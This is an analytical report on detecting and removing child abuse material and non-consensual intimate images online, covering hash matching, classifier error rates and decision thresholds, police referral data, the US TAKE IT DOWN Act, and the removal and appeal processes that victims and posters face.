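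CSAM lists have a similar gap. More than 200 organizations used the IWF's services in 2025, according to its *Our Dynamic Lists*, and its *Highlights of the year* describes a tool that lets small companies check uploads against more than three million IWF hashes for free. In the US, however, companies scan against NCMEC's list voluntarily, and Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* points out that some do not, including some that have built their own tools. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does require platforms to look for identical copies of an intimate image that someone has validly reported.

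### What a hash may reveal

In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) trained generative AI to produce an approximate copy of an image from its hash. They tested it on four kinds of hash, including PDQ, which Take It Down uses. The results often showed the right hair colour, face shape and some of the background. This contradicts Take It Down's assurance to users that nobody could recreate an image from its hash. StopNCII also asks people to trust that a hash reveals nothing about the image.

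The reconstructions from PDQ codes were far from copies. When Hawkes and colleagues compared the reconstructions' PDQ codes with those of the originals, an average of 55% of the bits matched. Unrelated photographs match on about 50%, so a 50% match can't mean that half of an image's features have been recovered, although the researchers suggest it does. Other measures gave higher scores, though. The researchers tested faces, not intimate images, and used little training data and modest equipment, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Even a rough likeness could be damaging for someone in a small community.

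Hawkes and colleagues conclude that services should protect hashes almost as carefully as the pictures themselves. They propose a cryptographic method called private set intersection. One side supplies the reported hashes and the other supplies the hashes of everything on its servers. The method reveals only the hashes that appear in both sets:

revealed to the platform = *X* ∩ *Y*

Here *X* is the set of reported hashes and *Y* is the platform's. If a woman reports three pictures and only one is on the platform, the platform learns that hash and nothing about the other two. Existing versions of the method need a lot of resources on a site with billions of images. The researchers knew of none that suited this arrangement and left designing one to future work.

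In the meantime, the researchers advise people to report only pictures that are already online or that they have serious reason to think someone will soon post. A teenager threatened by a blackmailer could still use Take It Down under this advice, and for that teenager the danger of publication is surely greater than that of a leaked hash. The advice to hold back makes more sense for someone who is cautious but has no specific reason to expect a leak. The researchers wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023 and got no reply.

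### Pictures that matching cannot find

Hash matching can only find a picture that somebody has already listed, so it could not have caught any of Grok's millions of images when they first appeared. A woman can list a nudified picture of herself once she has a copy, but the tool that made it can make another from the same original photo in seconds. If the new picture differs too much to match the first, she has to find and list it as well.

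She may not have a copy of an authentic picture either, especially if someone took it secretly. STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* quotes a woman in contact with many survivors, who said they felt they had to start "trawling the internet" for pictures of themselves. She thought the sites and their moderators should be responsible for this. Ofcom's Jess Smith replied that under the new measures "you need to report it once". That would be a real improvement for someone who has the file, at least on platforms that use the list, but someone who has only heard that a picture exists would still have to find it first.

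End-to-end encryption also limits hash matching, because only the sender and recipient can read a message and the company's servers have no picture to hash. In 2021, Apple announced a system that would check photos on people's own devices against a list of known CSAM before the photos reached its cloud storage. According to Hawkes and colleagues, privacy groups objected that governments could pressure Apple or NCMEC to add other kinds of pictures to the list. Apple abandoned the plan. Britain's Online Safety Act contains a power to require scanning of encrypted messages for child abuse, but the government conceded that this was not yet technically feasible.

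Ofcom's measure on intimate images covers only content that users communicate publicly, although Ofcom regards the risk of this abuse as particularly high on instant messaging services. A picture shared in a private group chat can therefore reach everyone a woman knows without any system checking it against a hash list.

Even a perfect match identifies only the file, not the conditions under which the person pictured agreed to its use. This rarely matters for CSAM, which is illegal almost wherever it appears, but it can matter a great deal for images of adults. Suppose a creator sells a photo on OnlyFans, finds it on another site and adds it to StopNCII's list. OnlyFans is a partner, so its software could match the photo on her own page, because the hash doesn't record that she allows it there and nowhere else. OnlyFans could avoid this mistake by checking whether the uploader is the verified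 creator, but other platforms would need her to tell them which accounts, if any, may post it.

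## Error costs and where to set the threshold

Hash lists, age estimators and nudity classifiers all make two kinds of error. A false negative, or miss, leaves up an image that breaks the rules. This mainly harms the person depicted, because strangers can keep viewing, saving and sharing the image. A false positive mainly harms the poster, who may lose a lawful picture or a whole account, or come under police investigation. Both errors can harm the same woman if a platform deletes the pictures she posts of herself and leaves up stolen copies.

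Lowering a given classifier's threshold catches more abuse but usually also flags more lawful pictures, and raising it does the reverse. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how much harm to accept for people whose lawful pictures are flagged in order to prevent harm to victims of abuse.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision depends on three numbers: the base rate π, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*.

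precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose people upload 10 million intimate images, of which 50,000 (0.5%) are violations. A classifier with 90% recall catches 45,000 of them and misses 5,000. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also wrongly flags 99,500 of the 9.95 million lawful images. Its overall accuracy is about 99%, but its precision is only 31%, because 45,000 of the 144,500 images it flags are violations.

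The same classifier gives very different results when violations are more or less common:

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450,000 | 95,000 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 45,000 | 99,500 | 31% |
| 0.05% | 4,500 | 99,950 | 4% |

On a test set in which half the images are violations, the classifier's precision would be 99%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, but precision would be much lower on a customer's ordinary uploads, where violations are far rarer.

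Official documents also confuse these measures. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) reports on companies that voluntarily scan messages for child abuse. It states that a CSAM classifier from Thorn, an American nonprofit, can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Neither figure implies the other. With 90% recall, both can be true only if about one in ten scanned images is CSAM.

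Microsoft told the Commission that it identified about 26,000 CSAM items among the 9.6 billion items it processed worldwide in 2024, or 2.7 per million. At that base rate, only about one in 400 flags from a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would be correct. Microsoft surely missed some CSAM, but the true rate would have to be tens of thousands of times higher for one in ten items to be CSAM.

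### The probability at which to act

Precision alone doesn't tell a platform whether to act, because the two errors may do very different amounts of harm. Let *p* be the probability that a particular image is a violation, *C*_FP the cost of acting wrongly and *C*_FN the cost of a miss. If the platform acts, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *pC*_FN. Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which gives:

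act when *p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

If missing a nonconsensual picture does ten times as much harm as wrongly restricting a picture for a short time, the platform should restrict any picture with a probability of being nonconsensual above 1/11, or about 9%. If a wrongful police report does twenty times as much harm as a miss, the platform should report a picture only when that probability is above 20/21, or about 95%.

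The rule applies to each image, so a platform can go wrong if it looks only at average precision across all flags. Suppose it lowers the threshold of the classifier in the first example, which raises recall from 90% to 94% and doubles the false positive rate to 2%. Precision across all flags is then 19%, still above 9%. But the change adds only 2,000 correct flags and 99,500 wrong ones. Because only 2% of the extra flags are right, the platform should not restrict those images.

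Setting the threshold also requires *p*, the actual probability that an image is a violation, and a classifier's score usually isn't that probability. A platform can convert scores to probabilities by having moderators check a sample. If 60 of 200 images that score around 0.9 turn out to be violations, *p* for that score is about 30%. This works reasonably well for nudity, but moderators would also be guessing about consent, so the platform would have to find out from the people depicted.

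### Blurring, holding, removing, banning and reporting

A platform can respond to a suspicious image in several ways, each with its own error costs. The figures below are invented and assume that leaving a violation up does 100 units of harm. For each action, *C*_FN is the part of that harm the action would prevent.

| Action | Harm prevented if the image is a violation | Harm done if it is lawful | Act above |
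|---|---|---|---|
| Blur it behind a warning | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Hold it until a moderator looks | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Remove it permanently | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Ban the account | 100 | 400 | 80% |
| Report the poster to the police | 100 | 2,000 | 95% |

Blurring barely inconveniences a lawful poster, but it does little for a woman whose ex-partner posted the picture, because anyone who clicks can still see it. A ban also removes everything else on the account. At the first example's average precision of 31%, only blurring and holding would be justified.

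Each threshold in the table comes from comparing an action with doing nothing, but the platform also has to compare the actions with one another. An image with a 40% probability passes the threshold for permanent removal, which has an expected net benefit of 10 units (40 units of harm prevented minus 30 caused). Holding the image has an expected net benefit of 34. Permanent removal based only on a classifier's output is therefore hard to justify when the platform can hold the image for human review.

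Holding flagged content works only if someone reviews it. At one minute per flag, one moderator would need about 300 eight-hour days to review the 144,500 flags in the first example. If the wait grows to weeks, a hold in effect removes the content without anyone having decided to remove it, and a mistaken hold does more harm.

The figures for bans and reports are the most open to dispute. A ban may protect people the same account would have targeted next, so it can prevent more harm than one image causes. A report may lead the police to a child who is still being abused. If missing that child is twenty times worse than wrongly reporting a parent, the threshold for reporting falls from 95% to 5%. Both thresholds seem defensible, for different kinds of case.

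### What companies disclose about their errors

The best public figures on error are for CSAM. Five companies reported to the Commission for 2023 and 2024, and three of them gave error rates based on a substantial number of cases. One of the three is Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm |
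| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored or account actions reversed after an appeal, as a share of all items acted on |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Automatic flags on which moderators took no action |

Yubo's error rate is much higher than Meta's, but the two companies measured different things. Yubo's figure covers detecting new CSAM and grooming, which is far harder than recognizing a known file, and it includes flags that human reviewers rejected before any user was penalized. Meta's figure counts mistakes that the company acknowledged after it had acted. LinkedIn reported an error rate of 0% for 2023, based on zero appeals and zero reversals.

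Meta's rate leaves out wrongful removals that nobody appealed. In 2023, Meta acted on 3.6 million items from EU users. They appealed about 254,500 of those decisions, and Meta reversed about 11,600, which is 0.32% of all the decisions and 4.6% of the appealed ones. If the unappealed decisions were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Meta made about 164,000 mistakes. The true number is probably between 11,600 and 164,000, because people whose pictures were lawful have more reason to appeal, though fear or embarrassment may have stopped some of them.

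Google's figure is more informative because reviewers checked the flags directly. They rejected 18 of 1,576 hash matches in 2023 and 10 of 1,834 in 2024. The Commission also cites an estimate that PhotoDNA produces at most one false positive in 50 billion. That rate could hardly explain 18 rejections, so it is more likely that the software matched the files correctly and Google's reviewers disagreed with whoever had put them on the list.

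None of these companies reported how much abuse its tools had missed. A company could lower an error rate that counts only false positives by flagging less content, even if its tools then missed more abuse. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026) reports that in February 2026, during New Mexico's child safety lawsuit against Meta, the company's lawyer told the jury that Meta had repeatedly warned that harmful content gets past its safeguards.

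### What reaches the police

Companies report suspected CSAM to NCMEC, the American clearing house, which passes the reports to police around the world. Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 of these reports in 2024, of which 106,353 (52%) were criminally relevant under German law, according to the Bundesministerium des Innern's *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025). In 2023, 89,336 reports were relevant, just under half of that year's total (Bundestag, 2025). Meister's *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026) found that the BKA was still getting more than 500 reports a day, about half of them irrelevant to criminal law.

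Meister calls the other half false reports, but the figures don't show that all of them were mistaken. An image may be illegal in the United States and lawful in Germany, or a report may lack the facts needed to establish an offence. The German figure measures how often a report concerned a crime under German law, after software, company staff and NCMEC had all been involved. It gives a fair idea of what the police have to sort through, but it is not a classifier's error rate.

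Even fewer reports lead to a case. The BKA's president said the agency had forwarded about 16,000 cases from the 2024 reports to the German states, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. That is one case for every 13 reports, but the other 12 were not necessarily worthless. Sweden told the Commission that several reports about the same user can become a single police case.

In *An Garda Síochána unlawfully retains files on innocent people* (2022), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published a breakdown by Irish police of the 4,192 referrals the force received in 2020. Police marked 852 as child abuse material and 471 as not. Another 606 were "below the threshold", 506 were of undetermined age, and 940 had internet addresses that led nowhere. Only 409 were "actionable". The police did not explain these terms.

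Precision in the Irish data could therefore be anywhere from 20%, if only the 852 were correct, to 89%, if all but the 471 were. The real figure must be well inside that range, since categories such as "self-generated" probably include illegal images. Trained officers often cannot judge age from a picture either, as the 506 referrals of undetermined age show. The police gave children playing on a beach, nudists and adult pornography as examples of content they would not pursue.

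American investigators have also complained about tips that lack evidence. Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* (2026) reports an officer's testimony in the New Mexico trial that his department's tips from Meta had doubled between 2024 and 2025 and that many lacked crucial images, videos or text. Briefly's *Meta's AI sending 'junk' tips to DoJ, US child abuse investigators say* includes officers' remarks to the Guardian that some tips described nothing criminal, while others pointed to a possible crime but omitted the evidence. The testimony came from one side of a lawsuit and doesn't give an error rate. Precision would not capture the problem of missing evidence, because a tip can be right about a crime and still be useless to the officer who receives it.

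Useless tips also harm people other than the poster. An officer who spends the morning on a beach photo has less time for a child in danger. A platform that lowers its reporting threshold to avoid missing anyone may therefore cause the police to miss cases. The harm from a false report depends on how many other reports the police already have.

Reports from the public aren't necessarily more accurate. Austria's hotline, Stopline, has handled more than 392,000 reports since 1998, and on average about 25% concerned illegal material. heise online's *Youth Protection 2025* gives an accuracy of 74% across 28,598 reports to the German hotline FSM. People report different things to each hotline, and the gap in accuracy is a good reason not to treat any one percentage as the normal error rate.

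Police can also make mistakes through automation. In 2025, Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, told the hosting company Flokinet that two videos on its servers were child pornography. One showed the composer Hans Zimmer making film music, and the other was a song by a Spanish opera singer. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) reports that the BKA had automatically collected every link from criminal sites it had seized and asked hosts to delete the contents. Flokinet objected within two hours, and the BKA withdrew the notice later that week, after a journalist asked about it. No image classifier was involved, but a host that trusted the police or feared a legal deadline would have deleted both videos.

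### Can a platform undo its mistakes?

People who favour low thresholds often argue that a platform can restore a lawful picture it has wrongly hidden but can't undo strangers seeing an abusive one. The argument is sound for a blur or a short hold. If Instagram hides a holiday photo until the next morning, the poster loses very little, whereas an abusive image left up could spread to other sites overnight.

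It works less well for permanent removals and bans, because a platform may never reverse a decision even when it can. Mark, the father who photographed his son for a doctor, never got his account back. Google received 297 appeals against CSAM-related suspensions in the EU in 2023 and reinstated 10 accounts. In 2024 it received 216 appeals and reinstated 19 accounts. Many of the other accounts presumably deserved suspension, but the Commission says companies supplied too little information to draw conclusions from such numbers.

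Lost time can cost money too. A creator who sells pictures loses sales for as long as a ban lasts, and some of her subscribers may not return. Two of the Oversight Board's earlier cases concerned a transgender and non-binary couple who were raising money for one partner's surgery. Instagram removed photos of them bare-chested with their nipples covered, under its rule on sexual solicitation. Meta eventually restored the posts, but the couple may have missed donations in the meantime.

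A police report is the hardest action to undo, because the platform no longer controls what happens. The Irish police kept the email addresses, screen names and internet addresses of people whose pictures they had found to be innocent. They told ICCL that there might be no legal basis for this. The Gist's *The Sandcastle Files* quotes a later statement in which they defended the practice, saying that they had created no crime records and that the data had "no impact on any person". In the same statement, they said one reason for keeping the data was that it might be used as intelligence in future investigations, which is hard to reconcile with having no impact. RTÉ reported that the data was in a separate database that only a specialist unit could open. That limits the damage, but innocent people, such as a parent who sent a relative a beach photo, remain on file.

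Harm also increases with exposure. An image that three people see in ten minutes does less harm than one that stays up for a week, although even three viewers can be devastating if one is the woman's employer. Most of the benefit of quick action therefore comes from the first hours. The platform can get that benefit by placing a hold on the image, then take longer to decide whether to ban or report.

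### Whose lawful pictures come down

An overall false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of all lawful pictures, and one group posts 2% of those pictures. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of that group's lawful pictures, the group receives 20% of all wrongful flags.

Breast cancer information is the best-known example. In October 2020, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about symptoms of the disease because some of its photographs showed nipples, even though the nudity policy allowed them in such posts. The company restored the post only after the Oversight Board selected the case. The company later changed its system to send more such posts to human reviewers.

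Commercial classifiers made similar mistakes when two journalists, Mauro and Schellmann (2023), tested tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon on photographs of men and women for the Guardian article *'There Is No Standard'*. The tools tended to rate pictures of women as more sexual than comparable pictures of men. Microsoft's tool rated a US National Cancer Institute picture of a breast examination as sexually explicit with 82% confidence. The journalists chose the pictures themselves, so the test shows that the bias existed but not how often it led to a removal.

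Art raises the same problem, since painted and photographed nudes can have similar shapes. *An Art-Centric Perspective on AI-Based Content Moderation of Nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three nudity classifiers on artistic nudes and found biases by gender and artistic style. A method that combined the image with text did better than classifiers that used only the image.

Much of the evidence on LGBT users and sex workers comes from surveys. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) found that transgender, Black and politically conservative respondents reported more removals than others. Transgender respondents often said that platforms had removed their posts as adult content even though the posts followed the rules. Blunt, Wolf and colleagues (2020) surveyed 262 sex workers, activists and organizers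 for *Posting Into the Void*, and those who did both sex work and activism reported the most trouble with platforms.

Surveys like these can reveal harms that no platform publishes, but people who have lost posts are more likely to answer, and the researchers could not check each removal against the rules. Neither survey can show whether a wrongful removal came from a classifier, a moderator or another user's malicious report. An audit would need the platform's own records and independent reviewers to reassess a sample of the removed pictures.

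More recent tests suggest that giving classifiers written rules reduces false flags. In ModerationBench, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged far fewer posts from verified organizations once it had the platform's policy. That should help hospitals and museums, whose purpose is often clear from the account. It may help less with posts by transgender women or sex workers who use ordinary personal accounts, and the benchmark did not report errors for those groups.

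### Can one scale hold both harms?

The decision rule requires a platform to express a woman's humiliation and a father's lost account in the same units. Many people would refuse to do this, and the Commission partly refuses too. It writes that, given what abuse does to a child, it would be neither possible nor appropriate to judge whether scanning is proportionate by the number of children rescued. It then finds "no indications" that the scanning is disproportionate, while conceding that the data cannot settle the matter. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against message scanning, objects that legislators should not make the scanning permanent on such evidence. His objection has force because the companies have not supplied the figures that would reveal harm, so the lack of evidence of harm is weak support for a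 permanent law.

A platform that declines to weigh the harm of wrongful removals against the harm of misses still has to set a threshold, and any threshold implies a ratio between the two. If a platform automatically removes images that have a probability above 98% of breaking its rules and does nothing about the rest, it is treating a wrongful removal as 49 times as bad as a miss (0.98 / 0.02). Few platforms would defend that ratio in public. Writing down the assumed ratio at least lets outsiders dispute it.

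The formula also assumes that a correct action harms nobody, yet minors make up almost half the suspects in German cases about sexual images of 14- to 17-year-olds. According to the Bundesministerium des Innern, young suspects have often filmed themselves or forwarded something without thinking. The formula counts a report about a 15-year-old's picture of herself as a success, even if the investigation harms her. Adding up harms also ignores who suffers them. Small delays for a hundred people may add up to the same total as one ruined career, but they are much easier to justify to the people affected.

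A platform can use the rule without agreeing on exactly how much worse one error is than another, by testing a range of ratios. If a miss is 5 to 50 times worse than a short hold, the threshold for holding lies between 2% and 17%. An image with a 31% probability is above the threshold at every ratio in that range. For police reports, plausible ratios gave thresholds from 5% to 95%, so the rule cannot determine whether to report most images. To decide, the platform needs facts about the particular case rather than more precise scores, such as whether the child appears to be in current danger or whether a parent was writing to a doctor.

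## Removal requests and appeals

The people who know such facts are usually the depicted person and the poster, and platforms hear from them mainly through removal requests and appeals. A woman who asks a platform to remove a picture can say that she is the person shown and never agreed to its publication. A poster who appeals can explain who took the picture, why, and with whose permission. Either may lie or be mistaken, but both can give evidence that no classifier could get from the image.

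US law now gives the depicted person a fast way to be heard. It gives the poster none.

### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The U.S. Congress passed the Act in April 2025, and its removal rules took effect on 19 May 2026, a year after it became law. A valid request must be in writing and contain four things:

1. A physical or electronic signature from the depicted person or someone she has authorized to act for her.
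2. Enough information for the platform to find the image.
3. A brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform determine this.
4. Contact details.

The Act doesn't require a person requesting removal to send an identity document, swear an oath or prove that she is the person in the picture. A friend can file the request with her authorization, although Meta doesn't accept friends' reports as evidence under its own rules.

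A platform must remove an image as soon as possible after receiving a valid request, and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The FTC, which enforces these duties, tells businesses that people do not have to report the duplicates themselves. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says it is still uncertain how hard a platform has to look. A cropped copy or a second nudified version of the same photo is not identical, so the person depicted may have to file a new request for each.

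The test for removal is simpler than the test for the crime. Prosecutors have to show that the image was not a matter of public concern, and that publishing it caused harm or was intended to. A removal request only has to concern an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone published without her consent. The exceptions for medical teaching and legal proceedings also apply only to the crime. A platform could therefore have to remove an image even if posting it was not a crime.

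The duties cover public websites and apps that mainly host what users post, including messages, and any site that regularly publishes NCII. Email and internet access providers are exempt, as are most services that choose their own content. A platform that fails to comply risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. Individuals who publish the images face up to two years in prison if the images show an adult and three if they show a minor. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reported one conviction and two arrests under the criminal rules around the time the removal rules began.

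On the first day, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or have no process for them. The week before, its chairman had written to 15 companies, including Meta, X, Reddit and Apple. FTC staff also drafted a letter warning nudification sites that they appeared to be covered platforms. The FTC was still inviting complaints in late September through its page *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). No FTC case against a platform under these rules seems to be public yet.

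The Act does not require platforms to tell posters about a request, let them respond or hear their appeals. It also sets no penalty for false requests. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US copyright law, provides all of these protections. Under the DMCA, a poster can send a counter-notice, and the platform then generally restores the material within about two weeks unless the claimant sues. Someone who knowingly makes a false claim can be liable for damages.

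### Removal without inquiry

Critics object that the Act encourages platforms to remove pictures without checking whether the request is true. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) calls it "a weapon of mass censorship". Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told the technology publication Indicator that the short deadline, large fines and immunity for wrongful removals create a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She worries that people will use the Act against trans people, sex workers who post willingly, and political speech that the administration dislikes. Donald Trump had told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too".

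The immunity is the main reason for the imbalance. A platform that removes an image in good faith, because the circumstances make its publication look unlawful, is not liable even if the publication later proves lawful. A platform that investigates, believes the poster and leaves the image up has no similar protection.

The threshold formula in the previous section gives an idea of how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a platform loses $10 (an invented figure) when it annoys a poster by wrongly removing a picture, and $53,088 when it wrongly leaves one up. It saves money by removing any reported picture with more than about a 0.02% chance of being non-consensual. If only one in a hundred pictures wrongly left up leads to a fine, the expected cost of each falls to about $531 and the threshold rises to about 2%. Most requests would surely still be above that, so the platform would have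 little financial reason to look into them.

Some of the Act's critics are victims' advocates. *Mapping the Burden*, by Harlan, Jo and Crockett, reports two concerns from the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs the American helpline for NCII. The group warned that the law has no safeguards against false complaints and is therefore "highly susceptible to abuse", and that people whose lawful pictures are taken down may have no recourse.

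Harlan and colleagues nevertheless defend removing images first, arguing that leaving up a non-consensual image does far more harm than temporarily removing a lawful one. They say the platform should remove the image on the depicted person's word, check afterwards, and restore it if the claim turns out to be wrong. They answer the free speech objection by citing research that this abuse itself silences people, because victims leave the platforms where it happens.

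Harlan and colleagues' argument justifies hiding a picture temporarily but not removing it permanently without hearing from the poster, and they don't claim that it does. Their proposal depends on a strong appeal process, and they regret that the Act doesn't require one. Adding one would do victims little harm as long as the picture stayed hidden during the appeal.

The Act may also give platforms more room to investigate requests than its critics fear. The FTC says platforms should tell people whether they removed the reported content, "or if not, why", so it evidently expects some refusals. Platforms break the law only if they fail to "reasonably comply". But until the FTC or a court explains when a refusal is reasonable, a cautious company will probably refuse very few requests.

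Other countries have chosen similar or shorter deadlines. Britain adopted the same 48 hours through an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. In February 2026, India cut its deadline from 24 hours to two after a complaint from the depicted person or someone acting for her. The shorter deadline is much better for the woman when the complaint is genuine, but it leaves a platform with millions of users almost no time to have a person review a doubtful complaint, which makes a later appeal even more important.

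### Two ways to report the same pictures

Before the Act, a victim's best chance of getting a picture removed was often to report it as a copyright violation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on X in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*. They generated nude pictures of five fictional women and used facial recognition and image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They then used ten new accounts to post each picture once, making 50 posts.

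The researchers reported 25 posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity, writing "This is a photo of me. I do not consent to it being posted." They reported the other 25 through the copyright form, claiming to own the photo and making the legal statements the form requires.

| | Copyright reports | Non-consensual nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images removed within three weeks | 25 | 0 |
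| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours | None removed |
| What happened to the posting accounts | Temporary suspension and a copy of the report | No penalty or notice |

The 50 reports were not independent tests. X removed all the copyright-reported images of each invented woman within minutes of one another, so it may have made only about five decisions about them. The posts also averaged just eight views, so X might have been slow to review them if it prioritizes widely seen posts. But low view counts can't explain the difference between the two groups, because the copyright posts had just as few views.

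The lead researcher concludes in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), a university news article, that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The audit supports this for X in 2024, but it is also good evidence for critics of fast removal. Acting under a legal duty, X removed 25 AI-generated images without checking the copyright claims, which were made in the names of five fictitious women with randomly chosen addresses.

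Copyright is a poor substitute for a privacy law in other ways. The photographer usually owns the copyright, so a woman can file a copyright claim over a selfie but not over a picture her ex-partner took. X also sends the poster the whole report, including the reporter's name and address, which could be dangerous if the poster is stalking her. The TAKE IT DOWN Act avoids both problems.

The duty to look for identical copies should also prevent a problem that Li and colleagues found while preparing the audit. When they reported one copy of a picture, X left an identical copy online, even if the same account had posted both. The audit predates the Act, so it cannot show whether X obeys the new rules, but other researchers could repeat the audit with the new form.

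### What victims report

The audit used invented victims, but *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 American victim-survivors, conducted between April and August 2025. The main incidents dated from 2011 to 2024, and five participants had been minors at the time. Some resolved their cases within hours, while one needed two to three years and two were still reporting images when interviewed.

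Participants' most common complaint was that platforms answered late or not at all. One woman's picture stayed on Tumblr for two weeks, by which time people had copied it to other sites. She and others objected strongly to platforms leaving pictures visible while reviewing reports. Another participant asked Google four to six times to remove results from sites that kept re-uploading the same pictures, and had to find and look at the pictures again for each new request.

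Some platforms answered complaints but rejected them. Instagram told a woman that accounts did not break its rules by using her nude photos as profile pictures and sending her insults and threats. Another woman reported a man on Discord who had offered her money for sexual images while she was a minor. The server's volunteer moderators banned her for "teen self-endangerment", and she lost access for several days. When she later reported the case to Reddit, she left out some details because she was afraid of another ban.

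The forms also limited what people could say. Someone had used one participant's photos for a fake Instagram account. The participant could have reported impersonation, harassment or sexual content, but only one at a time, and searched online for the category most likely to work. In another case, an impersonator showed images of a woman in leggings to people from her own Muslim community. She was comfortable with some people seeing her dressed that way, but not this audience, and the form had no category for that.

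The study cannot show how often platforms fail, because it had only 13 participants, recruited partly through an advocacy organization and accounts that many survivors follow. Their experiences do fit a larger pattern. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, in which more than half of those who reported NCII got no response from the platform. In that study, 41% of participants had reported content more than three times to try to get an answer.

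### Forms and outcomes in 2026

Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026, looking for a way to report AI-generated NCII. By the deadline it had found some route on every service except Apple's App Store. Not all were easy to use. Bluesky appeared to require an account, and Snapchat's menu did not mention deepfakes. Victims may also struggle to find a form through a search engine, because advertisements for paid removal services can push it down the page.

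Harlan and colleagues reviewed the forms of seven services between February and May. All seven had at least one route for people without an account, but none gave a clear date for a decision or a way to ask follow-up questions. X and TikTok hid the reported picture only from the person who reported it. This spares the victim from seeing it again, but doesn't stop classmates or colleagues from passing it around. The other services didn't say what would happen to the picture during the review.

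These checks show that the forms existed but not whether they worked. Reddit provides one of the few figures on outcomes. It took action on 49.7% of the 137,536 reports of non-consensual intimate media it received in the first half of 2025. The rest could include false, mistaken and duplicate reports, as well as reports from genuine victims that Reddit rejected. Harlan and colleagues want platforms to publish how many reported pictures they reviewed and found not to be NCII, which would help to show how common false requests are. An independent check of a sample of refusals would help even more, because the platform's own count would include pictures it wrongly judged not to be NCII.

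AI may help people make removal requests. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026), a pilot study, mentions an earlier chatbot meant to help survivors write a letter that meets the legal requirements. A tool like this could prompt a frightened person for the location of the picture and a signature, so that she doesn't send an incomplete request. Helping her give her own account is a much safer use of a model than guessing what she would have said.

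### Banned for exploiting children

People who post content have had similar trouble getting a hearing. From the spring of 2025, many people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Instagram or Facebook accounts for child sexual exploitation. In July, the BBC reported on three people whose accounts were restored after it raised their cases with Meta's press office. More than 100 others had contacted the BBC about bans they considered wrongful. Meta acknowledged an error affecting Facebook groups but denied a wider problem with accounts.

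One of the three, a man in Aberdeen, had appealed through Instagram. Meta responded by permanently disabling both his Instagram and Facebook accounts, and reversed the decision only after the BBC got involved. Similarly, Google restored a Colorado mother's account after the New York Times asked about it. Questions from a journalist can get a company to reconsider a ban, but very few banned people can find a journalist to take up their case.

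The complaints can't be used to estimate an error rate. People who had exploited children could also claim to be innocent, and most of the people who contacted the BBC had no independent confirmation. The restored accounts are better evidence because Meta reversed its own decisions. They show that its appeals process could miss errors that its staff recognized once they examined the cases properly.

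People accused of this offence have particular difficulty defending themselves. If the notice does not identify the picture, they can only deny the accusation in general terms. If it does, they may risk committing a crime by showing the picture to anyone else. A person banned over a beach photo of her own children could explain it in a sentence, but only if Meta tells her which photo led to the ban and gives her a way to reply.

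Reported success rates for appeals vary widely. As the previous section described, Meta reversed 4.6% of the decisions on suspected CSAM that EU users appealed in 2023. For adult nudity and sexual activity, Harlan and colleagues report 894,000 appeals worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and 750,000 restored items, which would be a success rate of 84%. That may be an overestimate, because Meta's enforcement reports also count items that it restored without an appeal. Even so, 750,000 restorations in three months means that Meta had taken down many lawful pictures.

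### What "13% fewer mistakes" measures

In July 2026, Meta said that its new AI moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff. This is a relative figure, so it doesn't show whether the error rate of either is acceptable. It would be the same if staff got 10 decisions in 100 wrong and the tools got 8.7 wrong, or if staff got one in 1,000 wrong and the tools got 0.87 wrong.

It also combines errors that harm different people. In this invented example, both groups made the same number of decisions:

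| | Abusive images missed | Lawful images removed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| AI tools | 47 | 40 | 87 |

The AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes in total but remove twice as many lawful pictures. With the opposite balance of errors, they could protect posters better and victims worse. A single total also gives a picture wrongly hidden for an hour the same weight as a mistaken ban for exploiting children.

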